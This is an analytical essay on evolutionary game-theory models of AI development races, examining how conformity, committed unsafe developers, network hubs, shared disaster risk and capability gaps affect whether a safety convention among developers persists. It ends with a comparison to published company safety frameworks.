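In a finite population of Z developers, the ratio of the two takeover probabilities is the product of γ(i) over all mixed populations, where i is the number of unsafe developers. Conformity multiplies each γ(i) by e^(κ(1 − 2i/Z)). These factors cancel in the product because they form inverse pairs. With 100 developers, for example, the factor for 30 unsafe developers is the inverse of the factor for 70. Conformity therefore leaves the ratio unchanged, and risk dominance still determines the long-run ranking, with the same threshold of 0.778.

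Each takeover becomes less likely, though. A new strategy starts in the minority, so conformity works against it until half the population has adopted it. After that, conformity helps it, but at most enough to offset the earlier resistance. The table shows the effect for 100 developers at a setback probability of 0.75 and β = 0.01, with one attempt a day.

| κ | Attempts to overturn the safety convention | Time | Attempts to overturn the unsafe convention | Time |
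|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 17 months | 13,000 | 35 years |
| 0.1 | 4,500 | 12 years | 110,000 | 300 years |
| 0.2 | 43,000 | 120 years | 1 million | 2,900 years |
| 0.5 | 48 million | 130,000 years | 1.2 billion | 3 million years |

SAFE's long-run share is 4 per cent in every row. But the safety convention lasts about 80 times as long at κ = 0.2 as it does without conformity, even though conformity of that strength is barely noticeable in a single comparison. This greatly benefits an industry that starts out safe, but it also keeps one that starts out unsafe stuck for correspondingly longer.

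A safety convention that lasts longer does not always have a higher barrier. At a setback probability of 0.90, κ = 2 makes a takeover by one defector even less likely but lowers the barrier from 82 to 67 per cent. If a shock made three quarters of developers unsafe at once, the industry would tend to return to safety without conformity but not with it.

In two-team races, the ranking also holds when developers experiment often. The proof by Antal and colleagues compares each mixed population with its mirror image, and the conformist term has opposite values in the two, so it cancels. If developers alternate between a payoff rule and a conformist rule of the same logistic form, the ratio changes but stays on the same side of 1.

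Molleman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that conformism hinders the evolution of cooperation. They divide 1,000 players into groups, within which defection earns more than cooperation. Players mostly copy members of their own group but occasionally copy someone from a group that is doing better. A single cooperator is more likely to convert everyone if some updates are random than if the same share is conformist, because conformity and payoff-based copying both work against a lone cooperator among defectors. Conformity seems to help when compared with a population that only follows payoffs, but only because it replaces some payoff-based copying, which favours defection. Random updating replaces the same amount, so it is the right benchmark. However, they study how cooperation gets started, and conformity favours a convention that already exists.

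### When one example is not enough

Sociologists use the term complex contagion for behaviour that people adopt only after seeing several others adopt it. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2024), in *Social learning with complex contagion*, combine this with payoff-based copying. In one version of their model, a player samples a few others, considers switching only if all of them use the other strategy, and then decides by comparing payoffs. If x is the share of unsafe developers and g is the sample size, a safe developer considers UNSAFE with probability x^g. When g = 1, the model reduces to ordinary copying.

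Putting this into the race adds the following term to the exponent that favours SAFE:

(g − 1) ln[(1 − x)/x].

This term has the same effect as κ(1 − 2x), except that it grows without limit as unsafe developers become rare. In a very large population, a safety convention with g above 1 can therefore resist a small enough group of defectors at any setback probability below 1, however much they earn. But the group may have to be very small. With g = 2 and βu = 5, the barrier is 7 per cent at a setback probability of 0.5, 20 per cent at 0.6 and 66 per cent at 0.9. The long-run ranking again stays the same, because the term changes sign when the two shares are swapped.

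Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin reach a more cautious conclusion, that complex contagion stabilises cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma only if selection is weak enough relative to the cost of cooperating. This condition results from using a weak-selection approximation of the copying formula, and it disappears under the exact formula. They also consider values of g below 1, which make players unusually ready to consider a rare strategy. Cooperators and defectors can then coexist, so a safety convention among such developers would always contain some corner-cutters.

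### Conflicting results on networks

In the models discussed so far, any developer could copy any other. When players interact with and copy only their neighbors in a network, published simulations have given conflicting results on whether conformity helps cooperation.

Peña and colleagues placed 10,000 players on two kinds of network. On a ring, where each player has the same small number of neighbours, conformity increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by helping cooperators form clusters. On a scale-free network, where most players have few links and a few hubs have many, conformity often reduced cooperation. When players there had eight links on average and at least a fifth of updates were conformist, cooperation fell to about the level found on rings.

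In their explanation, a hub usually earns more than its neighbours because payoffs add up over all of a player's games, so the neighbours copy it. When a hub defects, its neighbours start defecting as well, which lowers the hub's earnings until it is likely to switch. A cooperating hub earns more as its neighbours copy it. Conformity interrupts this process because a hub that follows its local majority can copy defection from neighbours who earn less.

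Szolnoki and Perc (2014) reach the opposite conclusion in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*. They make a fixed share of players permanent conformists and let the rest follow payoffs. On a square grid without conformists, defectors took over completely once the temptation to defect exceeded 1.037 times the reward for mutual cooperation. With enough conformists, cooperators could dominate even when the temptation was up to about 1.5 times the reward. Conformists smooth the borders between clusters of cooperators and defectors, and the players who follow payoffs then push those borders outwards in favour of cooperation. Too many conformists remove this advantage, because a population of only conformists is equally likely to end up with either strategy.

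Much of the disagreement comes from how the models count payoffs. Szolnoki and Perc found that conformity also helps on scale-free networks, but only when they divided each player's payoff by its number of links. When they used total payoffs, as Peña and colleagues did, they too found a negligible or slightly negative effect. The race papers average a developer's payoff over its encounters, which is closer to the version in which conformity helps.

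Most of these runs started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, so they are better evidence of how a convention forms than of whether an existing one survives. Peña and colleagues varied the starting share and found that, on scale-free networks with conformity, moving from 45 to 55 per cent cooperators could change the outcome completely. Conformity could also help cooperators who began in the majority. A safety convention would begin with a much larger majority than 55 per cent.

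Permanent conformists help a safety convention less when there is no network. Szolnoki and Perc note that in a prisoner's dilemma where everyone can meet everyone, the players who follow payoffs all defect, and the conformists join them unless conformists are the majority. If the same holds in the short race at a setback probability of 0.6, the best possible result is a split industry, with conformists safe and everyone else unsafe.

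Developers might also change how they learn. In *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*, Szolnoki and Chen (2018) let players on a grid copy a more successful neighbour's copying rule as well as its strategy. In stag hunts, cooperation prevailed over a wider range of payoffs than when everyone copied based on payoffs. In prisoner's dilemmas, letting players copy the rule made no notable difference, and only defectors survived. If these results carried over to the short race, conformity would spread and protect safety when the setback probability is above 0.667, where payoffs already protect it, but not when the probability is lower, where only conformity could sustain the convention.

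### How people actually copy

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured how people copy each other by having 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. The students played in groups of 16, each against four neighbours, for 25 rounds, and after every round they saw what their neighbours had done and earned. They were more likely to switch strategies the more the best-performing neighbour with the other strategy out-earned them. The logistic rule fitted this pattern with β = 1.20, but that number depends on the size of the payoffs, so it does not carry over to the race. Defectors were harder to convert than cooperators, a difference that the race papers' rule leaves out.

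The students also conformed to some extent. They cooperated most often when all four neighbours had just cooperated, although defecting would then have paid best. Even in that case, they cooperated less than half the time.

Players seemed to choose at random much more often than the models assume. At first, imitating the best performer explained only 62 per cent of choices. A random choice between two actions often coincides with imitation, so in the simulation that matched the data, players chose at random about three quarters of the time at the start and 30 per cent by the end. Students whose neighbours all played as they did still switched 25 to 28 per cent of the time. In the race model, a spontaneous switching rate of 25 per cent corresponds to a mutation rate of one half. At that rate, even if every comparison between a safe and an unsafe developer left both safe, about 29 per cent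 of a large population would be unsafe at any time. No degree of conformity could then produce a safety convention, though companies would probably change course less casually than students in a 25-round game.

Whether people copy success also depends on whether they can see it. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) reports a similar game with 144 people, only 80 of whom were shown their neighbours' earnings. Overall cooperation fell from 50 to around 30 per cent in both groups. But when players could see earnings, their chance of changing their action rose more than twice as steeply with the difference in earnings.

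Their data can also be used to estimate the strength of conformity. Each additional cooperating neighbour raised the probability of cooperating by 2.7 percentage points, or about 11 points for all four. A player's own previous cooperation raised it by 35 points. If the 11 points reflected conformity alone, κ would be around 0.2. This would make either convention last considerably longer under weak selection, but at β = 0.1 it would be far too little to protect SAFE at a setback probability of 0.6. The estimate is crude because the regression does not separate the effect of the number of cooperating neighbours from the effect of the payoffs that come with them.

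The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han cannot provide a better figure. Its participants often matched their rival's last move, but each saw only one rival, so following the majority would look the same as responding to an opponent.

Other experiments cast doubt on copying as the main process. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, more than 70 per cent of participants' actions were consistent with imitating the best neighbour, but with only two actions to choose from, many of these matches could be due to chance. Simulated players who always imitated the best neighbour ended up with almost no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, never the intermediate level seen in the experiment. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares several updating rules with experimental results. Only reinforcement learning, in which players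 repeat what has worked for them before, reproduces all the results. If developers learned this way, a lone defector in a small industry would no longer benefit from hurting its rivals more than itself.

Molleman, van den Berg and Weissing (2014), in *Consistent individual differences in human social learning strategies*, found that some participants focused on their peers' success while others ignored payoffs and looked only at what their peers had done. Individuals tended to keep the same approach across different kinds of interaction, which supports models with permanent conformists over models in which everyone has the same κ.

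More recent evidence suggests that these habits are not entirely fixed. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 people, in which participants adjusted whom they learned from according to the rewards they had received. If companies do the same, conformity is least dependable when the probability of a setback is below 0.667, which is where a safety convention depends on it most. In that range, developers would repeatedly see that following the majority brought smaller rewards than following the few who had cut corners.

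## Committed and well-connected unsafe developers

In every test so far, an unsafe developer may return to SAFE when it sees safe rivals doing better. But a state programme with guaranteed funding, or a company whose founders think safety work is a waste of time, could stay unsafe whatever its rivals earn. Players who never change strategy are called zealots in the mathematical literature. The tests also treat all developers as equally visible, although a large company competes with more rivals than a small one and is watched by more of them.

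### Certain to win, but when?

Suppose that one of 100 developers is committed to UNSAFE and that there is no mutation. The population can no longer settle with everyone safe, because others can always copy the committed developer. It can settle only when everyone is unsafe, and chance copying will eventually lead there. The fixation probability of UNSAFE is therefore 1 at any setback probability, so it cannot measure how secure the convention is. Nakajima and Masuda (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, instead ask how long the takeover takes.

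With the race payoffs, the time committed unsafe developers need to overturn a safety convention depends heavily on their number and on the setback probability. At a setback probability of 0.70 and β = 0.1, one committed developer among 100 needs about 37,000 steps of the copying process on average, or 370 per developer. Five need about 2,200 steps, or 22 per developer. At a setback probability of 0.90, ten would need more than 10³⁰ steps.

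Nakajima and Masuda study N ordinary players and M zealots under the Moran process, keeping the ratio m = M/N fixed as the population grows. They find three regimes:

- The zealots' strategy tends to gain ground in every mixture. Takeover is fast, with a time proportional to N ln N steps, so each player reconsiders only about ln N times, up to a constant factor.
- The ordinary players settle into a stable mixture of the two strategies. Takeover requires a long run of luck, and the time grows as √N·e^(γN), where γ is a positive constant.
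- The ordinary players can settle either with few converts or with everyone converted. Starting from few converts, the time again grows exponentially with N, but once enough players have switched, the rest follow quickly.

In their examples, adding zealots lowers γ until it reaches zero, and takeover becomes fast.

Nakajima and Masuda have cooperation in mind, so their zealots always cooperate and have to win over defectors. In the short race the roles are reversed, with committed UNSAFE developers trying to win over a safe majority. The conditions hold for any two strategies, so the race payoffs can go straight into them. The regime with a stable mixture then drops out. If the risk-adjusted speed q is above one half, payoffs already favour UNSAFE and takeover is fast. If q is below one half, takeover is fast only when the committed share of the whole population exceeds

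1 − 2√(q(1 − q)).

At s = 1.5, that is 0.5 per cent of developers when the setback probability is 0.70, compared with an ordinary invasion barrier of 18 per cent. It rises to 8 per cent at a probability of 0.80, where the ordinary barrier is 57 per cent, and to 29 per cent at 0.90, where the ordinary barrier is 82 per cent.

Selection intensity matters more with zealots than without them. Nakajima and Masuda prove that, for any payoffs and any fixed share of zealots, takeover is fast below some threshold intensity. Zealots can convert others but can't be converted, so copying alone moves the population towards their strategy unless payoffs oppose it strongly enough. Without zealots, no other force opposes the payoffs, so weakening selection slows their effect but doesn't change the regime.

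They measure the intensity of selection by w, the weight of the payoff in a player's fitness. The remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to a constant that everyone receives. For the simplified race at 0.90 with 10 per cent committed, the threshold is w = 0.53. They also prove that a threshold exists when fitness grows exponentially with payoff. There, the odds of gaining rather than losing a convert are the same as under the race papers' copying rule, so a threshold exists for β too.

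### Ten per cent committed

In this example, the population is very large, the setback probability is 0.90, and 10 per cent of developers are committed to UNSAFE. The ordinary barrier in such a population is 82 per cent. The committed share is z, and y is the share of developers who have converted to UNSAFE but could still change back. D is the copying advantage of SAFE, equal to β times the payoff lead of safe developers over unsafe ones.

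A safe developer comes across an unsafe role model with probability z + y and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^D). A convert that compares itself with a safe developer switches back with probability e^D/(1 + e^D). Safe developers meet converts as often as converts meet safe developers, so the number of converts stops changing when z + y = y·e^D, or

z/y = e^D − 1.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, derive the same balance for committed cooperators. In the race at 0.90,

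D = βu[0.7 − 0.85(z + y)],

where u is again half the prize per round.

At β = 0.1, βu is 5 and D is about 3.1 when only the committed developers are unsafe. The balance is at a y of about 0.5 per cent, so the committed tenth wins over almost nobody and the convention holds among everyone else.

At β = 0.01, βu is 0.5 and D starts at only 0.31. A convert that compares itself with a safe developer now goes back to SAFE 58 per cent of the time. As converts accumulate, the payoff lead of SAFE shrinks, and no value of y satisfies the equation. Every developer that can change ends up unsafe, even though nine tenths of the industry began safe and safe developers at first earned about three times as much as unsafe ones. The outcome changes at a β of about 0.016, well within the range that the race papers use.

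The same equation gives the largest committed minority that a convention can survive:

| Setback probability (p_r) | Ordinary barrier | Largest committed share at β = 0.01 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 57% | 2.7% | 19% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 6.6% | 38% | 72% |

As selection gets stronger, the limit approaches the ordinary barrier, because a developer that compares payoffs accurately will not copy a less successful rival, however committed that rival is. The barrier is therefore a reliable guide to committed minorities only when selection is very strong. At β = 0.01, it is more than ten times the limit.

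Committed safe developers can offset committed unsafe ones. If another 10 per cent of developers were committed to SAFE in the β = 0.01 example, the safety convention would not collapse, and the industry would settle at about 32 per cent unsafe, including the 10 per cent committed to being unsafe. A legal duty that binds even a few companies could have this effect in the model, provided it prevents them from abandoning SAFE.

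The model has no bankruptcy, which is a somewhat doubtful assumption. At 0.90 and β = 0.1, a committed unsafe developer stays in business even though it earns less than a third of what safe developers earn, year after year. A developer backed by a government or a very rich owner might last that long, but an ordinary company probably wouldn't.

### Tipping points in other games

Cardillo and Masuda use the race papers' copying rule in several games, adding up to about one zealous cooperator per ordinary player. In a well-mixed population of 10,000 with β = 10, zealots made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, cooperation jumped from almost nobody to everyone once zealots made up about 15 per cent. The stag hunt has two stable conventions, so zealots only have to carry the population past the point where payoffs start to favour cooperation, and the prisoner's dilemma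 has no such point.

In the short race, committed unsafe developers therefore need to reach a tipping point to overturn a safety convention only when the probability of a setback is above 0.667. Below that, the convention collapses even if no unsafe developers are committed. Committed safe developers would then face the difficulty that Cardillo and Masuda describe, and under strong selection they could not make the industry safe by example alone.

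Their results for infinite populations depend on the strength of selection (β) in the same way as the race example. With one set of stag-hunt payoffs, the tipping point fell from about 40 zealots per 100 ordinary players at β = 10 to about eight at β = 1. At β = 100, they found no tipping point.

The copying rule matters too. Under replicator dynamics, in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, Cardillo and Masuda report a tipping point at a ratio of about 0.3 in all the games, however strong selection is. But their own figures for the strongest selection put it at 0.06 for the stag hunt and 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, and show no tipping point for the hawk–dove game, in which each strategy does better when rare. A tipping point therefore seems fairly robust in games like the stag hunt, though its position varies.

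Zealots can also tip a population that ignores payoffs. In the model in *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (Pickering, Szymanski and Lim, 2016), people pick up words from one another, and a committed minority needs a smaller share of the population to prevail when the others are divided among many words. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues prove in *Breaking co-existence* (2025) that enough zealots on one side can bring even an infinite population to consensus in their evolutionary games, whatever the payoff parameter. In a model without payoffs, however, they find that consensus can fail despite the zealots if a group's influence grows less than in proportion to its size, because small minorities then have unusually strong influence. If influence among AI developers worked this way, some safe developers would remain after an unsafe takeover.

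### The race on a network

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, let developers race and copy only their neighbours in a network. They compare three kinds of population:

- 100 developers who can all meet;
- 1,024 developers on a square grid, each with four neighbours;
- 1,000 developers on scale-free networks, with a few large hubs and an average of four links.

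The models use two types of scale-free network. In the more clustered type, two rivals of the same developer are often also rivals of each other.

Developers can play only AS or AU, and each starts with one at random. The payoffs are the usual ones, with a prize of 10,000 and races of 100 or a million steps. Selection is strong (β = 1). A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from its races, whereas in the earlier race papers it is the average. Each result for scale-free networks comes from 25 runs on each of ten networks.

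Placing developers on a grid changed the results very little. In short races, some safe play appeared just below the risk-dominance threshold, where the well-mixed population had none. Giving developers eight neighbours instead of four made little difference. Scale-free networks had a much larger effect. In the dilemma zone for short races, safe play survived over a wider range of setback probabilities, and the range was wider still on the clustered networks. Safe play did not survive everywhere, so Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend regulating short races.

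They report that in long races, scale-free networks encouraged some unsafe play that was good for developers as a group, but also some unsafe play when developers would have been better off playing safe. They conclude that diverse networks reduce the need for regulation, and even suggest deliberately making networks more diverse.

Almost all of this benefit comes from summing each developer's payoffs across its races. Dividing each total by the developer's number of links made the scale-free results look much like those for the grid. When payoffs are summed, a company with 50 rivals runs 50 races, can win 50 prizes, and looks far more successful than a company with four rivals, even if it does worse in each race. The network result therefore depends on whether large AI companies attract imitators because of their total revenue or their results per product, which is an empirical question.

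### Making a few hubs safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made developers permanently safe one at a time, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most links. In a short race with a setback probability of 0.5, which is inside the dilemma zone, unsafe play fell sharply as the hubs became safe. Converting developers with a medium number of links helped less, and the effect soon levelled off. At a setback probability of 0.1, where developers as a group prefer UNSAFE, unsafe play fell much more gradually as the hubs became safe.

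Position in the network mattered a great deal. Cimpeanu and colleagues found very little effect on the others when they instead made a random 10 per cent of a well-mixed population permanently safe, and they suggest that a much lower β would be needed to see one. This fits the calculation above for committed unsafe developers, in which refusing to change strategy makes little difference at β = 1. In a test with only a tenth of the hubs made safe, speeding up those hubs or giving them enormous payoffs brought only slight further improvement.

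The most striking result comes from the long race. Making the single largest hub safe, one developer in 1,000, was enough in most runs to bring everyone to SAFE. But the payoffs in that test already favour SAFE heavily. With a detection probability of 0.6 and a setback probability of 0.3, they are as follows:

| Earnings per round in the long race | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is AS | 1 | 2.04 |
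| Developer is AU | 0.67 | 0.90 |

With detection this likely, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so nothing would sustain UNSAFE in a well-mixed population under strong selection. The question is then why a scale-free network needed a safe hub at all.

Unsafe hubs are the likely reason. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that highly connected developers in long races tended to be unsafe whether or not this was good for the group. A hub with 50 unsafe neighbours earns about 45 per round in total, while a neighbour with four links can earn at most about 8, so the neighbour readily copies the hub and the hub almost never copies the neighbour. One safe developer in the largest hub breaks this pattern, because it earns more per link than unsafe hubs do and has more links.

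### Would an unsafe hub be as influential?

Cimpeanu and colleagues did not test committed unsafe hubs, but research on the prisoner's dilemma gives a reason to expect an asymmetry between safe and unsafe hubs. Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, and Peña and colleagues both explain that a defecting hub loses income as its neighbours copy it, while a cooperating hub gains. *A network criterion for the success of cooperation* (2009) also describes how defecting hubs weaken themselves.

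This argument is weaker in the AI race. Perc's defectors earn nothing from one another, but two unsafe developers still share a prize. In the simplified short race, an unsafe hub earns 2q from each safe neighbour and q from each unsafe one, so it loses only half its income if all its neighbours become unsafe. At a setback probability of 0.90, the income of a hub with 50 links drops from 15 to 7.5. A safe neighbour with four links, one of them to the hub, earns 3. It will still copy the hub because the hub earns more in total, although the hub earns much less per race.

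Whether UNSAFE spreads further depends on the setback probability. At 0.90, the new convert earns only 1.05, while its other neighbours, all safe, earn about 3. They don't copy it, and it tends to switch back, so UNSAFE stays close to the hub. At 0.70, the convert earns 3.15 and can spread UNSAFE further, even though SAFE is evolutionarily stable at that probability in a large well-mixed population. These figures assume that every developer except the hub has four links. If developers compared average payoffs instead, the hub would earn 0.30 per race at 0.90, and hardly any developers would copy it.

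An ordinary unsafe hub can also lose to a safe hub. A safe hub with only safe neighbours earns 1 per link, so it out-earns an unsafe hub with only unsafe neighbours if it has more than q times as many links. This threshold is three quarters as many links at a setback probability of 0.5, but only 15 per cent as many at 0.90. A committed unsafe hub would stay unsafe however much its rival earned. An uncommitted hub that changes course slowly can have a similar effect. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, a cooperating hub that rarely reconsiders gives its neighbours time to copy it, and a slow-moving unsafe hub would presumably do the same in the race.

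The two hubs also have to be directly connected. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) shows that developers in between can shield a defecting hub from a cooperating one. In *Complex Cooperative Networks from Evolutionary Preferential Attachment*, where the network grows, newcomers who link to a rich defecting hub eventually imitate it. A start-up that depends on competing with and learning from one dominant unsafe company could similarly end up imitating it.

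Unequal networks do not reliably favor safety. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) finds that cooperation depends on how many hubs cooperate rather than how many there are, and that the network's layout influences whether they cooperate. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, finds conditions in which close-knit clusters sustain cooperation better than hubs do, and in which inequality between players hinders it.

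Where safety does depend on the best-connected developers, losing a few of them is dangerous even if none becomes unsafe. Perc removed players from scale-free networks of 5,000. Removing up to 6 per cent at random had almost no effect on cooperation, but removing the best-connected 3 per cent replaced 87 per cent of the cooperators with defectors when the temptation to defect was highest.

*Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation* (2017) turned randomly chosen players into permanent defectors on several networks of 100 players. The networks least robust to these defectors were those in which everyone has about the same number of links. On an unequal network, a randomly chosen unsafe developer is usually a small one that few others copy, so a safety convention there could look very secure until one of the largest developers abandoned it.

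## How well the model fits actual AI companies

In the race models, developers copy one another without considering how their rivals will respond. Real companies do consider this, for example when their leaders propose slowing AI development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026).

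### Foresight instead of copying

Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms that can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed fraction g of the firms' full development speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can occur and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate δ with its rival's.

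The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- below (1 − g)(α − δ), racing can sustain itself and lasting restraint cannot;
- from there up to (1 − g)α, both can;
- above (1 − g)α, restraint can sustain itself and racing at all times cannot.

The middle range exists because a firm loses less when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. If both slow down, each gives up some growth but also suffers less from its rival's progress. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If its rival never slows down, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. So it races, although both firms would do better if both slowed down.

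The imitation model gives a similar result for the short race. At low risk developers race, and above a setback probability of 0.667 either convention can last, depending on the starting point. The two approaches differ at high risk. In the imitation model, an unsafe convention is stable at almost any setback probability because a lone safe developer loses the whole prize. In Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that slows down briefly keeps earning, and the safe interval is worth falling behind if racing is dangerous enough.

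In another version of the model, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead. In most of the middle range, restraint therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. The delay matters more here than it did for conditional safety in the long race, where a head start gave almost no advantage.

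None of this involves a binding agreement. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with a common rule that sets one pace for all labs. In an assumed scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, since they depend on the scenario and Gan fits the strength of competition to the assumed racing speed.

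In this model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas 0.0025 would be enough for the industry as a whole. The racing lab's threshold rises from 0.050 with two labs to 0.106 with four, so more competitors make restraint harder, as they do in the imitation model. If one lab alone adopts the common pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Each lab still gains by speeding up again even if all of them pledge to adopt that pace, so bargaining helps only if the agreement binds every lab.

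Many of the model's results still hold if developers look ahead instead of imitating each other. This change matters much more when a disaster harms others besides the developer who caused it.

### When a disaster hits everyone

In the basic race game, a setback harms only the developer who took the risk. In Han and colleagues' shared-risk variant, a safe developer loses a fraction γ of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a setback. An AS developer facing an unsafe rival therefore expects to keep a share 1 − γp_r of its round earnings.

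The short-race thresholds stay where they were, but in the long race sharing the risk leads to more unsafe play. Without detection, their formulas give these thresholds at the standard values:

| Share of payoff a safe rival loses (γ) | AS is risk-dominant over AU above p_r = | CS is risk-dominant over AU above p_r = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.683 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.737 | 0.500 |

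The extra harm lowers the earnings of safe developers but not those of unsafe developers, so developers who copy the more successful strategy have less reason to copy SAFE.

The variant covers only harm to a safe rival in the same race. When two unsafe developers race each other, each still suffers only from its own setback. If either setback wiped out both developers, and setbacks were independent, the short-race threshold for risk dominance would fall from 0.778 to 0.709. The threshold at which SAFE becomes evolutionarily stable would stay at 0.667.

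The model also leaves developers in other races unharmed by a disaster, which is a much bigger omission for anyone worried about catastrophe. If a disaster anywhere ended the race for the whole industry, everyone's expected payoff would be multiplied by the same chance of survival. In the simplified short race with s = 1.5, a lone unsafe developer would then earn three times as much as its safe rivals at any probability of disaster below 1, so the safety convention would have no invasion barrier. The danger would only shrink the gaps between payoffs, which has the same effect as a lower β. In practice the problem would be worse, because developers can copy one another only before a disaster, when the unsafe ones look successful.

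A developer that looks ahead would instead compare its own prospects. If it stays safe among safe rivals, it earns 1. If it cuts corners, it earns 3 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so it stays safe when p is above 0.667, the same threshold as in the original game with private setbacks. The published payoffs are therefore a fairly good description of a shared disaster if developers look ahead, but a poor one if they copy each other.

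Even a threshold of 0.667 is probably too high, because the worst result in the race game is a payoff of zero. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, treats disaster as a loss that can far exceed the gain from winning. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. The harm from losing to the rival doesn't affect this threshold, because a side can't lose to a rival that has paused. Adding a loss of the same relative size to the short race lowers the threshold for a forward-looking developer from 0.667 to about 0.07.

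The original assumption is more reasonable for ordinary setbacks. A lawsuit, a recall or a loss of customers falls mainly on the company responsible, and its rivals can see it happen and learn from it.

### Leaders and laggards

The basic race game assumes that developers who take the same precautions are equally fast. If one is instead 10 per cent faster and both play SAFE, the faster developer takes the whole prize. The slower developer earns nothing by staying safe, so in the simplified game it gains from cutting corners at any setback probability below 1. The faster developer is already winning and would gain only by finishing sooner, which is worth the risk only if the setback probability is below 0.333. When the developers are equally fast, the threshold is 0.667 for both.

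Some of this arises because the model assumes that the faster developer is certain to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a less extreme rule. Two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and greater capability raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both.

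Take a leader that wins 90 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. With the winner taking everything and little technological uncertainty, the laggard can raise its chance from 10 to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. The leader can raise its own only from 90 to 98 per cent. Their formulas then give the cost of catastrophe, relative to the value of a safe win, above which each state prefers to pause:

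| State | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | any cost | 1.0 |
| Laggard | 3.7 | 16.8 |

If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, equal states can sustain a mutual pause. With these unequal states, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. But inequality can also help if a catastrophe is five times as bad. Equal states could still race out of mutual distrust, whereas in this unequal pair the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

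Fudenberg and Koh also allow for a leader and a follower. In their restrained equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, because both firms can hold back once they are level, but the leader keeps racing if safety research is too far behind.

Among the imitation models, the network study by Cimpeanu and colleagues comes closest, since it includes a test with faster safe hubs. But unequal capability raises a more basic problem for imitation, because a laggard that copies the leader's precautions does not acquire the leader's speed. A safe leader's earnings make SAFE look good even to companies that would lose by adopting it, while an unsafe leader's earnings make UNSAFE look good even if its speed came from better engineers.

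### What company conduct shows

A safety framework is the closest thing AI companies publish to a strategy in the race game. It sets out the precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous.

Anthropic's original framework resembled Always Safe. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

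Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's promises to delay highly capable models depend partly on what its competitors do. Anthropic promises to delay such models if necessary while it has a clear lead. It also promises to do so when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will match or exceed their precautions. It does not promise to delay when a capable rival is careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

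The promise about careful competitors is much like the Conditionally Safe (CS) strategy, which in races with several teams also depends on every rival being safe. But a team playing CS trusts its rivals at first, while Anthropic asks for evidence first. The policy also doesn't call for dropping all precautions in response to a careless rival, since it includes plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead has no counterpart in CS and better fits the models with unequal capability, where a leader has enough of an advantage to wait.

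OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but by August it was preparing a new version, so the clause may have changed.

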